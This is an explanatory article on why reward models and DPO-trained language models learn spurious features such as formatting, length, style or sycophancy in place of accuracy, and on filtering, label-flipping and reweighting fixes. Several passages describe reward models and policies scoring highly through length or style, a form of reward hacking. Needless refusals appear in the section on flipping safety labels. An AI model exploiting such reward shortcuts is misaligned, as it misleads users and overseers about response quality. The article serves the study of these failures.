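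A strong correlation makes the spurious weight return to zero much more slowly. If c is 0.99 instead of 0.5 and the labels are equally unbiased, the spurious weight peaks at 0.039, almost level with the intended weight of 0.041. It then takes about 9,300 steps to fall to a tenth of its peak, because the model can learn which feature matters only from the rare pairs in which the two differ. Moya and colleagues used a correlation of 0.99 and a single pass through 5,000 pairs in their hotel experiment with a language model, so slow learning may account for some of the spurious preference they found.

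When the correlation is perfect, the spurious feature's weight never returns to zero. In another appendix example, one intended feature and the spurious feature always change together in the training comparisons. The simulated annotators give the intended feature a weight of 0.1 and the spurious one a weight of zero, but the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If both start from zero, gradient descent raises each to 0.05, and even unlimited data and training would not change that split. The paper's main theorem excludes this case by requiring an invertible matrix, and the post excludes it by assuming imperfect correlations. It is still the clearest case of a model learning a spurious feature from correct labels, because every label is consistent with either feature.

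## Which feature does the model learn when two fit the labels equally well?

In Moya and colleagues' example, gradient descent divided the weight equally between two features that always changed together, but only because they were the same size. If a model's internal numbers varied three times as much with formatting as with accuracy, gradient descent would give formatting three times the weight, so formatting would contribute nine times as much as accuracy to every margin. A language model probably encodes some features much more strongly than others, which would give those features an advantage before training starts.

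In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this advantage by training a model on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly.

### Setting two features against each other

Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The classifier can get every training label right by detecting either the code or the language. To find out which one such a classifier detects, the researchers tested it on English code and Spanish prose, the two combinations missing from training.

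| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

The classifier sorted the test passages by language. Spanish prose got the label for Spanish code, and English code got the label for English prose.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features, each with two values. Some features concern the whole text, such as an emotional tone or leetspeak (spelling with numbers in place of letters). Others concern whether the text contains a single planted word, a refusal, or at least one false claim. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allowed passages with all four combinations of values. The researchers trained on both possible correlations for each of these pairs, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small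 open model from Alibaba.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended features. The passages covered the same topics under both labels, so the model couldn't predict the label from the topic.

The researchers trained two kinds of classifier. For the first, they fine-tuned the model, adjusting all its weights until it answered X or Y correctly. For the second, called a probe, they trained a simple linear classifier on the unmodified model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a passage), averaged over the passage.

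To score a contest between language and code, the researchers took the log-odds of the label that language would predict and averaged them over the two kinds of test passage. The result is language's lead over code, and a negative lead means that code won. They then gave each feature a single number, its feature strength, chosen so that

lead of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Much as with Elo ratings in chess, the difference between two features' strengths predicts how far one leads the other. If language had a strength of 10, hedging 4 and lying 1, language should lead hedging by 6 and lying by 9. Findeis and colleagues calculate a different kind of strength, which measures how well a feature predicts the labels in a dataset. Here both features predict the training labels perfectly, so the ranking reflects which one the model learns more easily.

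To test the ratings, the researchers left out one combination of features at a time, refitted the ratings to the others and predicted which feature would win in the one left out. The predictions were right for 92.4% of combinations with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout 50%, so the ratings don't merely reflect differences in these properties.

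### Weak safety features

Language and leetspeak are among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest. So if every honest response in a preference dataset meant to teach honesty also had the same distinctive style, a model would probably learn the style.

The comparison puts lying at some disadvantage, because leetspeak changes nearly every word, while a passage counted as lying if it contained a single clearly false claim. The researchers made the losing features more extreme where they could, for example by making every sentence an obvious lie. One such passage, written in a flat tone, attributes the tides to clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic. A classifier trained to separate emotional lies from unemotional truths still grouped it with the unemotional truths, at odds of about 270 to 1.

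Across all the features, greater intensity moved the probes' log-odds towards the losing feature by only 0.22 on average and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. The log-odds of fine-tuned classifiers moved by 3.7 on average, enough to reverse 58% of the closest contests, but many leads were between 10 and 30. More blatant falsehoods help a fine-tuned model detect lying, but rarely enough to overcome a much stronger feature.

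### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

A short calculation explains most of the probe results. Suppose a passage's average activation is a baseline m plus one contribution from each feature. Spanish adds a vector u and English subtracts it, while code adds v and prose subtracts it. The average activations in the four groups are then

Spanish code: m + u + v

English prose: m − u − v

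Spanish prose: m + u − v

English code: m − u + v

A strongly regularised linear probe, meaning one whose training penalises large weights, points approximately along the difference between the two training averages, which is the direction u + v. To score a passage, it measures how far the activation lies from m in that direction. For Spanish prose, this gives

(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

The cross terms cancel, even if the two vectors are not orthogonal. The score for English code has the same size but the opposite sign. The probe therefore sorts both groups by language if u is longer than v, and by code if v is longer. If the lengths are 3 and 2, language leads by 9 − 4 = 5. A feature's strength is roughly the square of how far it moves the average activation.

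The measured activation differences predict probe strength well, even for odd features such as capital letters and random strings. The fit isn't exact, because features don't simply add up and averaging discards word order. Some rankings change with the layer probed. Language is weaker in the middle layers, for instance, but lying and sycophancy stay near the bottom throughout.

DPO has a similar bias in its first step. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a persona and "No" to statements that didn't. For each persona, let b be the average activation for the "Yes" statements minus the average for the "No" statements. When the model learns two personas together, the first update points along b₁ + b₂, and it helps the first persona more than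 the second by an amount proportional to |b₁|² − |b₂|². In their experiments, the loss fell faster for the personas with more clearly separated statements. But each persona had its own statements, so the model could still learn the slower one later. When two features always coincide, the model can fit the labels without learning the slower one.

### Why fine-tuning departs from the rule

The activation difference is a much poorer guide to fine-tuning. Across the 37 features, the probe and fine-tuning rankings had a correlation of 0.63. The largest disagreements were over planted words and other fixed marks, which were far stronger in fine-tuning than their activation differences suggested. One word barely changes the average over a long passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it. The researchers suspect that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on particular earlier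 words, explains the gap, but they couldn't establish this. Measuring the activation difference at the last word of the prompt, just before the model answers, raised the correlation with fine-tuning strength to 0.85.

The feature a model learns in fine-tuning can also depend on which values of the two features occur together. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones sorted new passages by mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones sorted them by confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which of them the model learned. Assigning each feature a single strength can't explain these reversals, and the researchers found no rule that predicts them.

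Training was also unstable when two features had nearly the same strength. About 40% of fine-tuning runs collapsed, and the model gave the same label to almost every passage. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. A developer who expects two features to be this close would therefore need several runs to learn much about the outcome.

### Reward models and DPO

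The researchers also tested whether the ranking holds in preference training, using an earlier list of 21 features. When they trained reward models on preferences in which quality and style varied together, the style features that had won the classification contests also dominated the reward models' scores. This result is the most relevant to preference data, but the researchers give no success rate for it.

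For DPO, the researchers trained a model to behave differently on two groups of passages, such as truthfully on the first and dishonestly on the second. They checked which feature of a new passage determined the behaviour. Where one feature was clearly stronger, the behaviour depended about 90% of the time on the feature that the classifier had learned. Training by imitation gave almost the same rate, so DPO seems to have no special tendency to pick the intended feature. But the competing features here apparently belonged to the text the model was responding to, whereas in ordinary preference data they belong to the two responses. The DPO result is therefore less direct evidence about length or formatting than the reward model result.

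The ranking also held fairly well across models. In tests on 100 combinations, the fine-tuning ranking for Qwen3-1.7B had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings for four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the probe rankings were almost identical. The ranking held less well with six classes, each with its own feature. Preference data have two outcomes, but usually more than two features could explain them, so strengths measured by comparing two features at a time may not predict which one the model learns.

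### Naming the intended feature and using a larger model

A developer can tell a model which feature matters. The researchers added an instruction to the classification prompt, such as to judge how many specific figures a passage contains and ignore everything else. In most contests, this moved the fine-tuned classifier towards the named feature, including when it had favored the other feature without the instruction. The instruction had little effect on probes because it hardly changed the passage's activations. A developer could try the same with a reward model by stating the intended criterion in its prompt, but the researchers tested this only on classifiers.

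They also repeated the safety contests on Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times as large. All the safety features became stronger in fine-tuning. Harmfulness improved a lot, but lying and sycophancy improved less and remained weak. Naming worked better at this size, even for lying. A larger model may represent truth more clearly, but that alone doesn't make truth the easiest feature to learn.

Evidence from deployed training recipes also suggests that scale alone doesn't prevent models from learning spurious features. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained to imitate the same sample answers. All three had picked up accidental patterns, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model showed these patterns most consistently, but the effect didn't steadily decline with size. The patterns came from imitation data,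 and the comparison doesn't show whether a larger model would learn accuracy rather than a style that predicts the labels equally well.

### How far to trust the ranking

The Redwood study's main author thinks it's more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong, and gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. AI tools did much of the work, running experiments that people had designed. The researchers checked the designs and confirmed that the code reproduced the main numbers, but they didn't review the code in detail. The author is most concerned about the generated passages, which the researchers only spot-checked.

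Faulty passages could matter most for lying. If the false claims were too obscure for a small model to recognise, lying would appear to be a weak feature because the model didn't know the facts. The experiment with blatant lies makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Earlier research also found the same kind of competition in very different models, which makes the general pattern more credible.

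### Simplicity bias

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on shapes with different colours and textures. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly represented colour, and when shape and texture did, they mainly represented shape. Even before training, a linear classifier could read colour from the networks more easily than shape, and shape more easily than texture.

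In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs of vehicles, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Replacing the digits at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while replacing the vehicles made almost no difference. In artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted only 95% of labels and more complex features predicted all of them. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

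Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation based on the cost of describing the data. A rule has a fixed cost, which is the number of bits needed to describe it, and a cost for each label that it predicts imperfectly. With N training examples, the total is

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

Suppose that a formatting rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.10 extra bits to encode each label, while an accuracy rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05 extra bits per label. The formatting rule uses fewer bits in total up to 18,000 labels, and the accuracy rule uses fewer after that. If both rules predict the labels equally well, however, they need the same number of extra bits per label, so the theory predicts that the model will learn the simpler rule however much data there is. Marty and colleagues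 tested the theory on images of digits with added colours and watermarks, and found that networks switched features in the order it predicted. In one case more data did harm, because the network eventually learned complex watermarks that predicted the training labels better than the digit did.

How simple a feature is for a language model depends on what the model learned before preference training. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily a classifier could extract grammatical features from models such as BERT and GPT-2. The easier a feature was to extract, the less evidence a model needed to adopt it in fine-tuning. Ease of extraction is close to the Redwood idea of strength, but Lovering and colleagues also varied how often the spurious feature appeared without the intended one.

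In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can extract and use it. They made one feature predict 90% of labels and another predict fewer, then enlarged the less predictive one in the input. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer could come to rely more on the less predictive feature, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it.

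This is compatible with the Redwood result that linear probes follow the larger feature. The two features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could learn how much weight to give each. In the Redwood training data, the two features always agreed, so only their size distinguished them.

### Gradient starvation

A feature that a model learns quickly can also stop it from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this gradient starvation, after finding that common features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second.

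Under the loss used for preference pairs, a pair pushes the weights less as its margin grows. Once formatting alone has produced a margin of 4, the pair pushes the accuracy weight only about one twenty-eighth as hard as it did at the start. A model can therefore reach a low loss without learning much about accuracy.

Annotators disagree in real preference data, which keeps the margins smaller but doesn't remove the problem. If they choose the better response 70% of the time, and formatting always accompanies it, the average gradient on both weights reaches zero at a margin of 0.85, which the model can reach using formatting alone. Pairs in which the better-formatted response is less accurate can restore the gradient towards accuracy, though less reliably when formatting is a much stronger signal.

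*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a change to the loss, called spectral decoupling, that penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In the paper's simplified theory, this penalty stops the learning of one feature from interfering with the learning of another, and in a small two-feature example it produced a more balanced classifier. The penalty doesn't distinguish the feature the developer intended from a spurious one, so a spurious feature that fits every label would still receive some weight.

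### Does DPO resist spurious features better than imitation?

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and KTO on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. SFT trains a model to imitate the chosen responses, while KTO learns from individual responses marked as good or bad. The researchers added a spurious pattern to either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested accuracy on a wider range of problems. The table shows the three models' average accuracy at 10% and 90%.

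| Task and pattern in the correct training answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: come from late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
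| Questions about a document: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

More spurious data often made little difference to accuracy and sometimes raised it. The largest drop came from SFT on "no answer", where the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0% despite its size. With DPO, the average drop was never more than about 3 points. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods can be relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT does better on questions about documents.

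DPO may have been stable simply because it changed the models very little. It made one pass through the data, while SFT made three at almost seven times the learning rate. At 10% spuriousness, DPO's accuracy on the document questions was also nearly the same whichever pattern the researchers added. The starting models' scores would help settle this, but Shuieh and colleagues don't list them.

Accuracy is also an indirect test of which feature a model learned. A model that adds an unnecessary date to every correct answer has learned the spurious pattern but can still have perfect accuracy. The "no answer" pattern lowers accuracy because a model that follows it gives "no answer" in place of the correct answer. Testing whether DPO taught the models to favour dates would require counting the dates in their answers, or comparing the scores they give to a wrong answer with a date and a right answer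 without one.

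## What does filtering do when the spurious feature is stronger?

Filtering removes pairs from the training set according to a rule. Developers like it because it needs no new labels. Some rules use a model's score. One such rule drops every pair in which a reward model scores the rejected response higher. Other rules use a named feature, such as length, and drop pairs until the longer response wins only half the time. When a spurious feature is stronger than the intended one, a rule based on a score tends to remove the pairs in which the two features favor different responses, while a rule based on the spurious feature can keep them.

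### Filtering the thousand pairs by score

Suppose the developer of the thousand invented pairs suspects that many labels are wrong. They fit a reward model to the pairs and keep only those where the model's ranking matches the label. The model gives formatting a weight of 1.39 and accuracy a weight of 0.62, so formatting decides its ranking when the two disagree. The developer therefore keeps 800 pairs and drops all 200 whose labels go against formatting. The table compares this filter with several others.

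| Pairs the developer keeps | Number | Formatting favours chosen | Accuracy favours chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 65% |
| Those the fitted model ranks as labelled | 800 | 100% | 65% |
| Those with the largest margins | 520 | 100% | 100% |
| Those with the smallest margins, ignoring sign | 410 | 68% | 32% |
| Those that a model favouring accuracy ranks as labelled | 650 | 80% | 100% |
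| A set balanced on formatting | 400 | 50% | 65% |

The first filter removes all 130 pairs in which annotators chose a plain, accurate response over a polished, less accurate one, and keeps all 280 in which they chose the polished one. A reward model trained on the remaining 800 pairs has no evidence against formatting, so its formatting weight grows for as long as training continues. The accuracy weight levels off at about 0.31, half its earlier value. If training stops when the formatting weight reaches 3, the model gives the polished wrong answer about a 94% chance of beating the plain right one, up from 68%. The developer may not notice, because the new model ranks every pair in the filtered data correctly.

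Keeping only the pairs with the largest margins leaves 520 in which the chosen response is both more accurate and better formatted. These pairs can't show which feature matters, so the model will learn whichever is easier, as in the Redwood contests. Keeping only the pairs with the smallest margins is worse, because it leaves 410 in which one response is more accurate and the other is better formatted, and the better formatted one is usually chosen. Gradient descent from zero then gives formatting a weight of 0.38 and accuracy a weight of −0.38. The model learns to prefer less accurate responses, even though the chosen response was more accurate in most of the original pairs.

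Filtering by score strengthens whichever feature the scoring model already relies on, so a different scoring model would give a different result. If the developer used an outside reward model that weighted accuracy more heavily than formatting, they would keep 650 pairs in which accuracy is right every time and formatting is still right 80% of the time.

### Confident predictions follow length

Singhal and colleagues found the same pattern in real data in 2023. They trained reward models on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD for five passes through the data and recorded each training pair's margin after each pass except the first. They grouped the pairs by average margin and measured how often the chosen response in each group was the longer one.

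Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. When a model confidently ranked one response above the other, the response it preferred was usually longer, whether or not the ranking matched the label. A developer who dropped the pairs where the model confidently disagreed with the label, treating them as labelling errors, would mostly remove pairs in which people had chosen the shorter response.

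The pattern was clearest in WebGPT, where it also appeared in the policy. The policy's average reward rose by 0.82 during reinforcement learning, but only 2% of that gain remained among responses of similar length.

Singhal and colleagues also tried filtering in the opposite direction. They suspected that a small set of easy pairs was teaching the models to favour length, so they kept only the low-confidence pairs, roughly half of each dataset. They measured the remaining bias as the correlation between length and reward across eight responses to the same prompt. This correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. It fell further on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31, but there the reward model's accuracy also dropped from 70% to 59.5%. The low-confidence pairs seem to have been hard for many reasons, so selecting them did little to separate quality from length.

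### What selection by margin has gained

Despite this early evidence, several later methods select pairs by their margins, and many of them improve benchmark scores. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the pairs with the largest margins. They assume that each label reflects the true reward difference plus a random error. These errors are most likely to reverse a label when the difference is small, and they also shrink the fitted weights towards zero. Selecting large margins avoids many of the reversed labels and counteracts the shrinkage.

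Their method combines the margin from an outside reward model with margins from small models briefly trained with DPO. With this method, training on 10% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored model responses, beat training on the full dataset by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's.

The argument depends on the errors being random. A preference for formatting is systematic, because it adds to the margin in every pair where the chosen response is better formatted. The pairs with the largest margins will then be those where the chosen response is both better formatted and more accurate, like the 520 in the example. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives another argument for large margins by proving that DPO converges faster on pairs where the reward and the policy's probabilities both differ widely in the same direction. DPO might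 well converge quickly on the 520 pairs too, but speed doesn't determine which feature the model learns.

Experiments differ on which margins work best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses to each prompt and paired responses from different points in the score range. Pairs with small margins did poorly. The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean score with one two standard deviations below it. For one Llama model, this beat the usual pairing of the best response with the worst by about 3 points. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs that are difficult for a DPO-trained model, and reports better results on RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2 than selecting pairs with large margins. Part of the difference may come from which model scores the pairs, since a pair can have a large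 margin under a reward model and a small one under the policy.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two measurements:

alignment potential = |reward model's margin| − |policy's margin|

A high value means that the reward model's margin between the two answers is large and the policy's is small. The absolute values guard against the reward model's mistakes. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favoured the right answer by 5.5. A formula without absolute values would give this pair 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and select it for training. Alignment potential gives it 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

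The formula would give the same 0.7 if the reward model were right and the policy wrong. For example, the policy might be much more likely to produce a polished answer than a plain one, while the reward model correctly scores the plain one higher. Training on that pair could correct the policy, but the developer would probably discard it, because the formula penalises strong disagreement whichever model is wrong.

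### Did anyone measure the spurious feature afterwards?

Some of these gains are reported with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the reference answers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports its 3-point gain in this measure. Deng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 54.99% and an ordinary one of 48.49% for a model trained on a selected quarter of newly generated pairs. Correcting for length raised the figure, so long answers can't explain that model's score. But the correction covers only length, and the judge may still reward headings or a confident tone.

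In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied an outside reward model to five public preference datasets. Its preferences matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them. Removing the mismatched pairs raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points, for both models they trained and all five datasets. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code, but none measures length, formatting or sycophancy.

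With the Tülu 3 data, filtering raised a Llama model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.8% to 61.3%. A filter based on style alone would have been unlikely to do that, so the outside reward model's scores probably reflected accuracy to some extent. That makes it closer to the example's accuracy-favouring model than to the one fitted to the invented labels.

The same filter did less well when Djuhera and colleagues used it alone to build a mixture from all five datasets. The Llama model trained on this mixture averaged 51.7%, compared with 54.0% when trained on the unfiltered Tülu 3 data, and its score on one mathematics test fell from 22.7% to 13.8%. For their best mixture, which averaged 56.0%, they also selected well-written prompts and added more examples of particular tasks. In the coding dataset, they noticed pairs in which both programs did the same thing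 but the chosen one had more comments. A reward model that scores code higher for having more comments would rank the chosen program first, so the filter would keep these pairs.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that length bias in the scoring models would corrupt the selection, so its method addresses the bias before selecting any data. It trains those models on a sample balanced by length and adds a length term to the loss so that the rest of the score can mainly reflect quality. This should protect short chosen responses, but a scoring model could still favour formatting or agreement.

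### Agreement between models

A developer might hope to avoid one model's biases by keeping only the pairs on which several models agree. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Deng and colleagues combine their scores with a formula that assumes the sources are independent once the correct label is known. If two models each give a label an 80% chance of being right, the combined probability is

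0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

If both models are responding only to formatting, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 80%. Deng and colleagues found that margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models correlated strongly after both had a round of DPO. They take this as a sign that a small model can be used in place of a larger one, but two models that learned the same shortcut would also agree.

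Public reward models often share training data too. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that all four reward models they tested were trained on the same dataset. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or used very similar training data.

A filter that requires models with different biases to agree with the label would still remove the conflicting pairs. If one model followed only formatting and another only accuracy, both would agree with the label in just 520 of the thousand invented pairs. In those pairs, both features favor the same response, so their effects can't be separated.

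Liu and colleagues tested how well agreement works by asking people to judge pairs that different filters had kept or flipped. Flipping a pair means swapping its chosen and rejected labels.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
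| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on AI labels guided by human examples | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both newer models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the larger one alone. The improvement came from human-verified labels, and its size depended on how people verified them. Adding pairs from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had written guidelines, search engines and other tools for checking facts and code, the gain was 3.2 points. The average score was 72.2 with no filtering, 74.2 after eight rounds of automatic filtering without human guidance, and 79.0 after filtering with human guidance.

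Unusually, Liu and colleagues also tested for style bias. They used RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer right answers to wrong ones when the styles differ. In its hard condition, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The older 27-billion-parameter model was right 88.9% of the time in the easy condition and 42.1% in the hard one. A new 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5%, but it was trained on 26 million pairs, many more than the older model, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to filtering. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the same 26 million pairs scored 90.3% and 54.8%, so the filtered data didn't prevent a small model from relying heavily on style.

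### Balancing on a named feature

A developer who knows that formatting is the problem can filter on it directly. In the thousand invented pairs, formatting favours the chosen response in 800 and the rejected one in 200. Keeping all 200 pairs where it favours the rejected response, and a random 200 of the others, leaves 400. In those 400, formatting predicts the label half the time, while accuracy still predicts it 65% of the time. The fitted weights are zero for formatting and 0.62 for accuracy.

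The developer removes pairs without looking at accuracy, so the accuracy weight doesn't change. Keeping one in four of the pairs in which the better-formatted response wins divides the odds of that response winning by four, whichever response is more accurate. This lowers the formatting weight by log 4, from 1.39 to zero. The developer loses 60% of the pairs, but the standard error of the accuracy weight rises only from 0.08 to 0.10.

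The result is this clean because accuracy and formatting are independent in the example. If formatting had been positively correlated with accuracy but annotators had ignored it, its weight would have been zero before balancing, and removing pairs would have made the weight negative.

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by length, grouping pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of 10 tokens (words or parts of words). For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they removed pairs with the longer chosen response until the numbers matched. In a separate experiment, they added about 25% more pairs, each matching a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt. Each cell in the table shows the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between reward and length.

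| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched responses added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing almost removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points. A model that ignores length must lose some accuracy if the longer response still tends to win in the test pairs. In the invented data, accuracy would fall from 80% to 65% even though the repair had worked perfectly. On Stack, the balanced model was still right 61.9% of the time, so it had learned something other than length, but on WebGPT it did little better than guessing. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the WebGPT result, because the longer response won only 55.7% of comparisons and balancing may have removed little more than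 a tenth of the pairs. The reward model had probably learned little besides length before balancing.

On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward barely changed. Balanced pairs prevent length alone from predicting the label, but a model may still reward something that usually comes with length, such as extra detail. It will then tend to give longer responses higher scores. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs may also sustain the bias.

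Balancing also had mixed effects on the policy. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the standard one, and AI judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the average fell from 94 tokens to 82, but the judges preferred the balanced policy's answers only 44% of the time. The judges may themselves have favoured longer answers. If so, the balanced policy won on Stack despite that bias, and it may have lost on RLCD partly because its answers were shorter.

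Balancing on one spurious feature also leaves the others uncorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length can redirect optimization towards other spurious features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. A developer who balances on length should therefore measure those two as well.

### Flipping labels

Instead of removing a pair, a developer can swap its labels. This is a stronger intervention because it trains the model to prefer the response that was originally rejected, which can do harm if the original label was right. In the invented data, the chosen response is better formatted in 800 pairs. Swapping the labels on a random 300 of these would reduce the share of labels that formatting predicts to 50%, as balancing does. But the chosen response is also more accurate in most of those pairs, so accuracy would predict only 56% of the labels instead of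 65%. Swapping just the 280 pairs in which the chosen response is better formatted but less accurate would mean that accuracy predicts 93% of the labels and formatting 52%, but the developer would need to know which response is more accurate in each pair.

Movva and colleagues had similar knowledge about safety in the Arena votes. Their refusal feature marked pairs in which voters had usually preferred an unsafe answer to a correct refusal. The researchers flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values of this feature, then retrained their reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the benchmark's other parts, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

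Flipping the labels worked because the feature was close to the intended contrast and the votes favored the wrong answers. Dropping the same pairs would have removed much of the evidence that unsafe answers are better, but it would have left few pairs showing that refusals can be better. A model trained on the remaining pairs might have moved towards 25%, but little in the data would have pushed it further. The small number of flips probably also helped protect the other scores.

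The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Flipping more pairs might help, but pairs further down the ranking may include needless refusals, and flipping those would teach the model to refuse harmless requests. Arena also uses these votes to rank chatbots on its public leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues applied their flips to the leaderboard, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

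Flipping by a model's score is riskier, because the developer hasn't named the feature that decides which labels to reverse. People disagreed with about 40% of the flips based on the older reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, compared with 8% for the two newer models. Adding flipped pairs selected by the newer models to the 26 million pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in RM-Bench's hard condition from 86.5% to 93.5%.

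## What does reweighting do, and when does it overcorrect?

Reweighting keeps every pair but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, so some pairs influence training more than others. It wastes less data than removing pairs. If the developer chooses the wrong target, the model can end up penalizing good formatting.

### Balancing the thousand pairs by weight

The standard method is importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, define an example's weight as its probability in the data the developer wants divided by its probability in the data the developer has. In the thousand invented pairs, formatting favours the chosen response in 800, or 80%, and the developer wants 50%. Those 800 pairs get a weight of 50/80, or 0.625, and the 200 conflicting pairs get 50/20, or 2.5.

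The table shows how much each group counts after weighting. Its last two columns give a second version of the data, in which well-formatted responses are more often the accurate ones.

| What favours the chosen response | Weight | Original pairs | Weighted | Correlated pairs | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and formatting | 0.625 | 520 | 325 | 560 | 350 |
| Formatting only | 0.625 | 280 | 175 | 240 | 150 |
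| Accuracy only | 2.5 | 130 | 325 | 90 | 225 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 70 | 175 | 110 | 275 |

In the original data, the two fitted weights must now add up to log(325/175), or 0.62, and the formatting weight minus the accuracy weight must equal log(175/325), or −0.62. The formatting weight is therefore zero, and the accuracy weight stays at 0.62.

Removing 600 pairs gave the same two numbers but kept less information, which the effective sample size measures:

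effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

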